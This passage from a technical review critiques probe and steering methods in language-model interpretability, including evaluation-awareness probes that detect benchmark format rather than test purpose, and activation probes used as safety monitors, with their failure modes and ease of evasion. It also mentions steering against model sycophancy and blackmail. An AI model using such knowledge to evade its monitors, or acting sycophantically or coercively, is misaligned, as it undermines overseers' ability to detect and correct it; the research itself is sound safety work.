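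*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from content more systematically. Probes for "evaluation awareness" are supposed to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, but test prompts are usually multiple-choice questions or other structured problems, while real prompts are usually informal. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table shows how many prompts each probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled as tests.

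| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training produced a probe that detects benchmark format. Rewriting the real requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality. The second probe does much better, but it was trained on examples from all four sources and may have learned to recognize those sources. Testing it on a fifth source would show whether it detects the purpose of a prompt.

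These results cast doubt on the baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used for their evaluation-awareness probe. The probe's AUROC of 0.816 was well above that of a random direction (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598), and they concluded that it had learned something meaningful. None of these baselines would detect a reliance on multiple-choice format. However, Devbunova did not test this probe, which Nguyen and colleagues had trained on different data from a larger model.

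### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a test of whether the probe does the work itself. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "knife" might always be a 3 and "door" always a 7. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word has which label. They then compared the two tasks:

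selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 5 points, so its success is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes with a hidden layer had low selectivity, while linear probes did almost as well on the real task and much worse on random labels.

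Even a difference of means, which has no trained weights, can fit arbitrary labels. Suppose that activations vary equally in D dimensions and that a researcher randomly divides sentences into two groups of n. On those same sentences, the difference of means will have an AUROC of roughly

AUROC ≈ Φ(√(D/n))

With D = 100, this gives 0.99 for 20 sentences per group and 0.82 for 120, but it would be 0.5 on new sentences. The main separation scores for pain and for threats between groups avoid this problem because both studies report results on held-out texts.

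Testing a probe on held-out texts does not help if they share structures with the training texts. A suitable control task for the threat vignettes would give each setting, such as a café or a subway station, a random label and test whether a probe can predict the label in new vignettes. If the probe succeeded, that would show that the method can pick up almost any pattern the vignettes share, which would make the separation between threats and controls less impressive. Nguyen and colleagues instead used random directions to test whether any direction would separate the prompts.

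### Negation

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect true statements. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes on negated statements and found that they failed to generalize. Adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves its topic and most of its words the same, so the failure suggests that the probes had learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

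The closest test for pain is the set of "numb" sentences, which describe an injury but deny that it hurts. They scored lower than the pain sentences but higher than the other controls, so the pain direction partly passes.

The threat directions also gave lower scores to statements that deny a threat, but negation is not the only difference between these statements and those that assert one. Abdurahman and colleagues began the assertions with "You strongly feel that" and the denials with "You do not feel that", so a direction that responds to emphatic feeling would also separate them. A statement such as "You strongly feel that Group B poses no danger to you" would remove the threat but keep the emphasis.

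### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how much worse the model became at predicting words, compared with removing the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the model's word prediction.

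In the pain study, ablation changed the replies of only one of 25 models. The other models may have had no distress to remove, or the ablation may have left information about pain in their activations.

Tagliabue and colleagues removed the denoised direction v′, not the full difference of means v. In the earlier example with four texts, v = (3, −1, 0) and v′ = (3, −0.5, 0.5). Removing the component along v′ leaves the two groups' averages this far apart:

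v − v′ = (0, −0.5, −0.5)

Projections on v′ are now zero, but a new probe could still use the remaining difference between the two groups, which is the part that denoising had taken out. Logistic regression does no better than a constant guess only when the two groups have the same average activation, and this has to hold at every layer from which the model might recover the concept.

The researchers also removed several dimensions at once, using pain directions from a range of layers, and compared this with removing a random set of the same size. This covers more of the possible routes, and the result was still null. But they checked the removal by testing whether projections on the removed directions had disappeared. Training a new probe on the ablated model would be a better check.

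The exception, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, offers some evidence that a model uses these directions. Its 26 joking replies to hostility fell to 17 when the researchers removed only the free version's direction and to 6 when they removed only the rigid version's. Removing the negative emotion direction, the fear direction or a random direction caused no drop. The effect is strikingly specific, but it appeared in only one small model out of 25 and could be an accident.

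### Controls for the pain direction

The pain study is a useful example because its central result goes beyond separating sentences. Harm aimed at the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than user suffering did. Tagliabue and colleagues tested three less interesting explanations for this gap.

#### Word content

The researchers applied the same recipe to averaged word vectors, using four different sets.

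| Measure | Language models | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for held-out pain sentences, free version | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity of free and rigid pain directions | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Harm to the model minus user suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| Rank of gaslighting among 21 categories | 1 | 4 to 10 |
| Rank of the user's physical pain | 21 | 16 to 21 |

The control, which averages word vectors, separates pain sentences quite well but does not reproduce the gap, so the average meaning of the words does not explain the gap. Set phrases or the form of an accusation could still explain it, because averaging loses both.

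The last row of the table weakens another of the study's claims. The researchers suggest that physical pain is less central to how models represent pain, partly because a user's physical pain scored lowest of all. But it also ranked 20th or 21st in three of the four sets of word vectors, so the low rank may have more to do with wording than with the models.

#### Being addressed as "you"

The harmful messages address the model as "you", while suffering users talk about themselves. To test whether this difference produces the gap, the researchers wrote 60 kind messages that also address the model, 20 each of praise, compassion and validation.

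| Messages | Pain score |
|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 |
| Kind messages to the model | −0.03 |
| Ordinary exchanges | −0.35 |
| User suffering | −0.60 |

Kind messages scored lower than harmful ones in 24 of the 25 models, so grammatical person alone does not explain the high score for harm. It could still explain a good part of the 1.03 gap between harmful messages and messages about the user's own suffering. Kind messages involve no harm to the model, yet they scored 0.57 above the user-suffering messages, which is more than half of that gap. This difference may come from the word "you", or from something that lowers the score when users describe their own suffering.

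#### The target of an insult

For the third control, the researchers kept the hostile words in 60 messages from three categories but changed their target, for example turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". Ordinary exchanges scored −0.36 in this version of the data.

| Category | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Denial of personhood | 0.70 | 0.19 |
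| Rude critique | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Changing the target removed about half of the rise above ordinary exchanges, a larger drop than on any of ten random directions, so hostile vocabulary cannot fully explain the rise. Some of the messages also changed in other ways, such as losing a demand, but the drop was nearly as large in the 41 pairs that differed only in target (0.39, compared with 0.45 overall).

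Half of the rise in the pain score remained when the rewritten messages insulted the user instead of the model, so wording probably contributes. The drop is also ambiguous, because a user who calls themselves an idiot may seem to be suffering, and user suffering lowers the pain score. The rewriting also changes "you" to "I", and the results for the kind messages suggest that this may matter. A message such as "My brother is an idiot" would keep the insult without making the user its target or an obvious sufferer.

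Together, the controls make it unlikely that vocabulary, direct address or hostile wording alone produces the gap, but they do not rule out a combination. A direction that responded partly to direct address and partly to hostile words would produce a high score for "You're an idiot", lower scores for praise and for "I'm an idiot", and the lowest score for a user's grief, much like the actual results.

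### The same tests for threats between groups

Abdurahman and colleagues ran some of these tests on their threat directions.

| Test | What the main text and Methods describe |
|---|---|
| New texts | 300 held-out vignettes per category, with the same structures as the originals |
| New format | Statements telling simulated characters whether they feel threatened |
| Other kinds of danger, such as floods | None |
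| Arbitrary labels | None |
| Word vectors or word counts | None |
| Negation | Statements denying a threat, which also differ in emphasis |
| Removing the information | None; the steering experiment subtracts a direction but does not ablate it |

The directions work on new wordings and in a second format, which many probes have not been shown to do. The main gap is the lack of a word-based baseline. Applying the same recipe to word vectors of the public vignettes would take a few minutes. If the word vectors separated realistic threats from controls almost as well as the model's directions do (d = 2.90), the separation would be weak evidence about the model.

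Direct address is less of a concern here than in the pain study, because both the threats and the controls use "you". But a control like the insult control would be useful. For example, "Another group blocks the entrance and keeps your group off the trains" could be changed to "Your group blocks the entrance and keeps another group off the trains", which uses the same words. The first sentence should score higher on a direction for threats to oneself, while both should score about the same on a direction for conflict or unpleasantness.

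### Correlational probes as cheap monitors

A company that wants to find risky conversations needs a score that ranks them above others at low cost. A feature that only correlates with risk is good enough for this as long as the correlation lasts, so the company does not need to know whether the model represents risk. It also doesn't matter whether the model already separates risky conversations from others or the probe learns to do so.

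In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built the high-stakes dataset that Bajwa and Poesio later used. They trained probes on synthetic messages and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and real conversations. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and reached an average AUROC above 0.91. Their performance was comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors, but they needed only about a millionth of the computation because the monitored model had already produced the activations.

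A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can still raise many false alarms if high-stakes conversations are rare. With a cut-off that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them and 999 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. That rate is too low to justify blocking users, but a second monitor would have to read only about 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. A looser cut-off would miss fewer high-stakes conversations but give the second monitor more to read.

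McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe combined with a language model. The probe scored every conversation, the language model checked those with scores closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores for those. For the same amount of computation, this usually worked better than either method alone. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the language model would mostly check harmless conversations, because those are the ones near the median. A deployed system would have to choose conversations differently, for example by sending the language model those with the highest probe scores.

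*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, trained on over a million labeled passages from AI agents' work. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%. Because the probe keeps track of earlier tokens and transforms what it reads, its success is much weaker evidence than a linear probe's that the model itself represents misuse, though this doesn't make it less useful as a monitor.

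A probe used for monitoring makes errors on inputs where its score doesn't correlate with the concept. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about leaving through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency". Humor sometimes lowered the score of a serious message, and so did putting a request for a travel plan before a request for help with harassment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost over ten times as much for similar results.

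Results can also differ between research teams. On real conversations from the same source, McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had an AUROC of about 0.96, while Bajwa and Poesio's had 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio suggest their smaller model is the reason. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, in which reducing the model from 70 to 8 billion parameters lowered the probe's score only from 0.916 to 0.887. Differences in training probably matter too.

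Labeled examples from the setting where the probe will be used can fix some of these failures. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, as few as 32 labeled conversations improved performance significantly, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Such examples do not help against people who deliberately avoid detection, because the features the probe relies on may be easy to change without making a request less harmful. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.

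## What a steering effect does and does not show

A steering experiment changes a model's activations, so it can support causal claims that a probe cannot. But a statement such as "the threat direction causes hostility" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction changes the behavior | Steer on harmless prompts and compare with other directions that disturb the model as much |
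| Removing the direction stops the behavior | Ablate it on prompts in which a threat reliably produces the behavior |
| The direction carries the effect of a real threat | Swap the component along it between matched threat and control prompts |
| It does so because it represents threat | Repeat the swap with other dangers, other responses, and changes that are unpleasant but safe |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as with a fire alarm. Pressing the button empties the building even when nothing is burning. Disabling the button may not keep people inside during a fire, because they can also smell smoke. Cutting the electricity silences the alarm, although the electricity carries no information about fire. If people also press the button for gas leaks, its wire can carry the effect of a fire without representing fire in particular.

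Most of the evidence on threat comes from adding a direction to a model's activations. Steering with a direction from Zen koans reduced blackmail, so a direction can change a behavior without being obviously related to the concept being studied. Ablating the pain direction gave inconclusive results, and Abdurahman and colleagues describe no ablation or swap in their main text and Methods.

### Swapping the component between matched prompts

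Suppose a prompt says "The gas tap was open all night. Ana wants to light a candle", and its control says "shut" instead of "open". A researcher runs both prompts and reads their projections on the threat direction v, which has length one. The control then receives the threat prompt's projection and keeps everything else:

h′ = h_control + (v · h_threat − v · h_control) v

If the control activation is (1, 3), the threat activation is (5, 4) and v is (1, 0), the swap gives (5, 3). The prompts should differ in one word so that their tokens line up. The swap should cover every token from that word on, because the model can copy the information to later tokens.

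The normalized indirect effect (NIE) compares the effect of the swap on a behavior Y with the effect of the threat itself:

NIE = (Y(control with swap) − Y(control)) / (Y(threat) − Y(control))

If the model warns Ana in 20% of its replies to the control, 80% of its replies to the threat and 50% after the swap, the NIE is 30/60, or 0.5. A value of 1 means the direction carries the whole effect, and 0 means it carries none.

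The researcher can also replace the threat prompt's projection with the control's. Suppose this lowers the rate of warnings only from 80% to 70%, which is 0.17 of the total effect. This would not contradict the NIE of 0.5, because the model may also recognize the danger by another route that is nearly sufficient alone, such as the smell of smoke.

The swap moves the activation exactly as far along v as the real threat does, so the researcher does not have to choose a steering strength. Abdurahman and colleagues tuned their steering strength on a small set of scenarios to avoid incoherent text, which does not measure how far a real threat moves the activation.

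### Directions that act alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, so a successful one need not represent the concept. Their proof starts from the fact that a small change in the activation h changes the output scores o almost linearly:

o(h + c v) ≈ o(h) + c J v

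J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each word's score changes with each number in the activation. Suppose the scores do not respond to some vector u, so that J u = 0. Then

J (v + u) = J v + J u = J v

and steering with v + u has the same effect as steering with v. The same goes for v + 2u, v + 3u and so on. All such vectors u make up the null space of J. If the output depends only on the first of two numbers, for example, (1, 0) and (1, 2) steer identically.

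The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a null space, and the evidence for a large one is weak. J has a row for every word in the vocabulary, about 50,000 by the paper's estimate, and only 4,096 columns in Llama-3.1-8B, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead measured how many dimensions the activations for 200 prompts vary in, and found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. They acknowledge that they have not shown these to be the same dimensions that affect the output.

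One of their own measurements suggests that a random vector perpendicular to v is not in the null space. They added such a vector, as long as v, and measured how far the output scores moved. A vector in the null space would not have moved the scores at all, but in Qwen this one moved them 85% to 105% as far as steering did.

The paper emphasizes that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further still. In Qwen, adding a vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v did. But replacing v also changes the activation more, because the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times as long as either. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within Qwen's range. Llama's ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence that some directions matter less.

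The behavioral tests used classifiers to score texts for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random vector u, at right angles to v, to v changed the scores by an average Cohen's d of only 0.06 to 0.19. The similar effect is unsurprising because v + u still contains all of v. Also, u had length one, whereas the researchers did not rescale v, which may have been much longer. Steering with u alone would better test whether unrelated directions act alike.

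It is also unclear how large the steering effects were. The paper reports that steering reliably shifted behavior and plots scores at several strengths, but none of its tables compares steered with unsteered text. Two vectors with almost no effect would pass an equivalence test. One result hints that the effects may have been small. For sentiment in Llama, two extraction methods gave directions with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only d = 0.19. If one had clearly made the text more positive, the other, which points partly the opposite way, would probably have made it more negative.

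The differences were larger in another of their tests, which compared v with v + u across several kinds of prompt. In that test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores for these traits, but higher variance should make d smaller, because d divides by the spread of the scores.

The proof still matters for threat concepts because researchers use the same direction to steer and to measure. In the example with two numbers, steering with (1, 0) and (1, 2) has the same effect, but the two directions give texts different scores, so successful steering cannot show which one is the right measure.

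A swap can distinguish the two directions. Suppose a real threat changes the activation by (4, 0). Swapping along (1, 0) transfers the whole change, so the NIE is 1. Swapping along (1, 2) adds (0.8, 1.6), but the output responds only to the first coordinate, so the NIE is 0.8/4 = 0.2.

The swap can also mislead by changing the output through a number that the threat does not affect. Suppose the output depends only on the first number, and the threat changes only the second, by 4. Swapping along (1, 1) adds (2, 2), so the output changes even though the real threat would not change it. Researchers should therefore check that the vector the swap adds resembles the actual difference between the prompts.

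### Why random directions are a weak control

Studies often test a steering vector by comparing it with random directions of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that this test is easy to pass. The paper evaluates a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B on 128 questions and compares it with 960 other directions.

They first made the directions comparable. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently, so they matched the disturbance instead. On neutral prompts, they measured how much steering changed the model's probabilities for the next token, from p to q:

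disturbance = average of Σ p log (p / q)

The sum runs over possible tokens, and the average covers 16 positions per prompt. For each direction, they adjusted the steering strength until this value was between 0.09 and 0.11. The disturbance grows roughly with the square of the strength, so a direction that disturbs the model nine times as much as another at equal strength gets about a third of the strength. They did not use the sycophancy questions for this adjustment.

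The comparison directions came from three families of 320 each. The real direction changed the difference in score between the two answers by an average of 4.23.

| Family | Construction | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | As strong as the real one | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction | 0.01 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Main components | Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 0.34 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
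| Sign-flipped | The original contrast pairs, with the two members swapped at random | 0.58 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The researchers had set the threshold at 0.01, so the direction passed against the first two families of comparison directions and narrowly failed against the sign-flipped family. They also required it to do better than the comparison directions on the questions where steering helped least, and it failed this second test against all three families. The overall result was therefore negative, although the researchers caution that they don't know how often a truly specific direction would pass the second test.

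The sign-flipped directions are a demanding comparison because many of them are nearly the same as the real direction. In the earlier example with four texts, the differences were (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0), which average to (3, −1, 0). Flipping the sign of the second changes the average to (−1, 1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of −0.89 with the original. When the differences in all pairs point roughly the same way, flipping signs mostly produces directions close to the original or its opposite. The four sign-flipped directions that outperformed the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it.

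Random directions are almost at right angles to the real direction, so we learn little about related concepts from them. They still had 26% of the real direction's effect on average.

| Approximate cosine with the real direction | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

These averages pool all three families. A direction with a cosine of 0.30 would easily beat most random ones. In the pain study, the fear direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the direction for anger and disgust. If the profile in the table also held for fear, which nobody has tested, steering toward anger and disgust would have about nine tenths of the effect of steering toward fear. Beating random directions would then be very weak evidence of which concept caused the effect.

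Steering effects can still be specific. Reversing the sycophancy direction reversed its effect, to −3.90, and the effect rose steadily with alignment. Luo and colleagues also found that a direction that made models continue English text in French passed their full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although it no longer passed in either model when they slightly relaxed the test's assumptions.

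In another experiment, they gave the models 64 facts in two versions, one in which the user was wrong about the fact and one in which the user was right. Steering against sycophancy raised the score for correcting a wrong user in both models and on both measures. In three of these four cases, it also made the models less supportive of users who were right, by more than the margin the researchers had allowed, so the effect looks more like contrariness than truthfulness. A study of threat could run the same kind of check by testing whether a direction that makes a model hostile toward an attacker also makes it hostile toward a friendly neighbor.

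### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt can produce. Steering may therefore show nothing about how the model processes real text.

A context window can hold only finitely many prompts. The activations that they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if adding a vector to one point landed exactly on another. To make this precise, Mishra and colleagues take the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation for some other prompt:

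g(Θ) = |h_steered(Θ) − h_prompt(Θ)|²

Here Θ stands for the model's weights. For networks with smooth activation functions, g is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in it. The paper constructs weights for which g is not zero, so the second case holds. It cites earlier work that extends the argument from random weights to trained ones.

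The theorem covers steering vectors computed by difference of means. Even a vector chosen to produce an exact match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

However, the theorem concerns exact equality and gives no minimum distance, so an unreachable state may be very close to a reachable one. Steering at a millionth of the usual strength would also produce an unreachable state, with no visible effect. So would a swap between matched prompts. The important question is whether the later layers process the altered state as they would a similar natural one.

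Bigelow and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 answers typical of a persona such as a psychopath. They also steered the model toward the persona. A simple formula predicted the odds of an answer in character:

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. On held-out steering strengths, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. The effects of steering and examples thus add together, so one can partly replace the other. With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model would need 36 examples to answer in character half the time, while a model steered at strength 1 would need 16.

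The additivity shows that steering can imitate the effect of a prompt, but not that both work the same way inside the model. The effects of two separate processes that each raised the odds of an answer would also add up. The formula breaks down at extreme steering strengths, so steered activations should at least stay within the range that real threats produce. Reporting that range next to the steering strength would let readers check this.

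### Effects that come from promoting words

Steering along a direction might also change behavior simply by making certain words more likely. Sun and colleagues propose this effect, which they call lexical mediation, to explain why steering along emotional axes changes how often models refuse requests. Llama refused less when steered toward higher arousal and more when steered toward lower arousal. In the unembedding, words typical of refusals lie lower in valence and arousal than words typical of compliance, such as "Here". Steering toward higher valence and arousal would therefore directly make the compliance words more likely.

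The first words of a reply strongly predict what follows. "I can't" appeared in 77% of the model's refusals and in none of its other replies. One experiment tested whether such words have a causal effect by saving the scores of 21 words typical of refusals at the first position of the reply and freezing them at those values for the rest of it. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the typical words include very common ones such as "I", and freezing these would disturb almost any text.

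The test also does not show that steering works only through these words, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism. Without freezing, steering toward low arousal raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points, from 86.5% to 90%. With freezing, it raised them by 18 points, from 26% to 44%. The steering effect was therefore larger with freezing, although Sun and colleagues say that freezing makes it collapse. Refusals may have been too close to their maximum to rise much without freezing, or the frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word.

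The concern with a threat direction is that it could promote words such as "attack" or "survival", which would lead a rating model to judge the text more hostile. Abdurahman and colleagues did see such words under very strong steering. They steered upper layers, so little processing took place between the addition of the vector and the choice of words.

A direct test would leave the activations unchanged and add c W v, the vector's contribution through the unembedding matrix W, to the final word scores. If this reproduced the steering effect, the earlier layers would contribute little to it. Researchers can also use answers whose words have no connection to threat. The buttons in the pain study had arbitrary names, so promoting words for pain could not directly favor the harmful button. Bigelow and colleagues used statements for which half of the in-character answers were "Yes" and half were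 "No", so promoting either word would not have produced their results.

Promoting certain words can be part of how a language model responds to a threat, since it can act only by producing tokens. For example, a model that has recognized a gas leak should make "Don't" more likely. It matters whether the direction does this only when a warning makes sense or in every situation.

### Threat and hostility in the simulated town

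Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that their results support a "functional cascade", in which statements about a threat induce an internal threat state, which aligns with hostility-related activations and causes hostile behavior. If hostility-related activations explained the behavior, the type of threat that changed them more should also have led to more hostile acts, but it appears to have led to fewer.

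| Measure | Realistic threat | Symbolic threat |
|---|---|---|
| Statements' scores on the hostility direction, compared with denials (d) | 3.89 | 6.38 |
| Rise in rated hostility when steering toward the threat | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Effect on bias toward one's own group in the town | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Effect on hateful language in the town | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Effect on hostile acts in the town | 0.33 | 0.16 |

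The last three rows are regression coefficients. They are comparable within a row but not between rows.

The steering results provide little evidence about the order. The difference between 0.37 and 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. Steering made the replies less friendly but not hostile, since both averages stayed below 2, which the rating model's prompt defined as neutral.

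The order of the hostile acts is more reliable. The researchers varied group sizes and how separately the groups lived in another 160 simulations, and the coefficients were again higher for realistic threat, at 0.28 against 0.13.

The alignment scores and the contrast between the two types of threat may both partly reflect how the statements end, because the symbolic-only statements end with a threat and the realistic-only statements end with a denial. Reversing the order of the clauses would be an easy way to test this.

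Statements that assert both threats do not fit the proposed chain well either. On the hostility direction, they scored above statements of realistic threat alone and below statements of symbolic threat alone. In the town, symbolic threat added almost nothing once realistic threat was present, since its coefficient of 0.16 and the interaction of −0.15 nearly cancel. Abdurahman and colleagues point out that the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects in both the activations and the behavior. The two are similar in that respect, but the order of the conditions still differs between them.

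One possible explanation is that the hostility direction partly measures attitudes. Symbolic threat had the larger effect on the characters' bias toward their own group, which matches the alignment scores. The researchers' analysis suggests that symbolic threat leads to hostile acts only through this bias, while realistic threat also has a direct effect of 0.17. But the 95% interval for symbolic threat's direct effect runs from −0.21 to 0.21, so that effect could be just as large. The analysis also uses the characters' questionnaire answers, so it does not test whether any activation mediates the effect.

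Another possibility is that the activations differ when the characters act. The alignment scores come from the statements alone, but a character in the town chooses an action based on a long prompt that also contains its personality, memories and plans. Projecting the activations when a character chooses would show whether symbolic threat still moves them further toward hostility.

Two links in the proposed chain have good support. The statements change the scores on the threat directions, and adding the hostility direction makes the replies hostile. The link between them, from threat to hostility, lacks support. The same statements score high on both, but this does not show that one leads to the other. Researchers could test this by adding the threat direction at an early layer and measuring whether the projection on the hostility direction rises in later layers. The finding that realistic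 threats provoke more hostile acts does not depend on this link, since it rests only on the prompts and the characters' behavior.

### An experiment that would support a causal claim

A convincing experiment would start with pairs of prompts about several kinds of danger, such as floods, illnesses, intruders and conflicts between groups. The prompts in each pair would differ by one word, like those about the open and shut gas taps. The researchers would compute the threat direction from all but one kind of danger and test it on the one they left out, so that a direction representing only a single topic could not pass.

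One test would have the model choose between two actions with arbitrary labels, swapped in half of the trials. The right action should also depend on the danger, such as going outside for a gas leak but staying in for a storm. If the direction represents threat, setting the activation along it to its value from a threat prompt should make the model more likely to choose the right action for each danger. A direction that made the model leave in both cases would represent something closer to an urge to escape.

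The researchers would swap the component in both directions, ablate it, and report the NIE for each kind of danger. With 200 pairs and a threat that changes the choice in 60% of them, the standard error of the NIE would be at most about 0.08, small enough to distinguish a direction that accounts for half of the effect from one that accounts for a tenth.

Control experiments would repeat the swap along directions for fear, unpleasantness and arousal. Random directions would be of little use as controls because matched prompts hardly differ along them. A second test would use prompts that differ in something unpleasant but safe, such as whether a neighbor has painted the fence an ugly color, and measure how much the model complains. Swapping along the threat direction should reproduce little of the difference in complaining, and swapping along the unpleasantness direction should reproduce much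 more of it.

To test whether threat leads to hostility, the prompts about group conflict could offer a hostile action, a protective one and an ordinary one. Suppose another group either guards or raids the grain store, and the characters can attack the group, lock the store or go to bed. If swapping the threat component made the characters lock the store more often without making them attack more often, the direction would carry the effect of the danger without causing hostility. If the swap also led to more attacks, and holding the hostility projection at its control value prevented the additional attacks, that would be direct evidence that threat leads to hostility.
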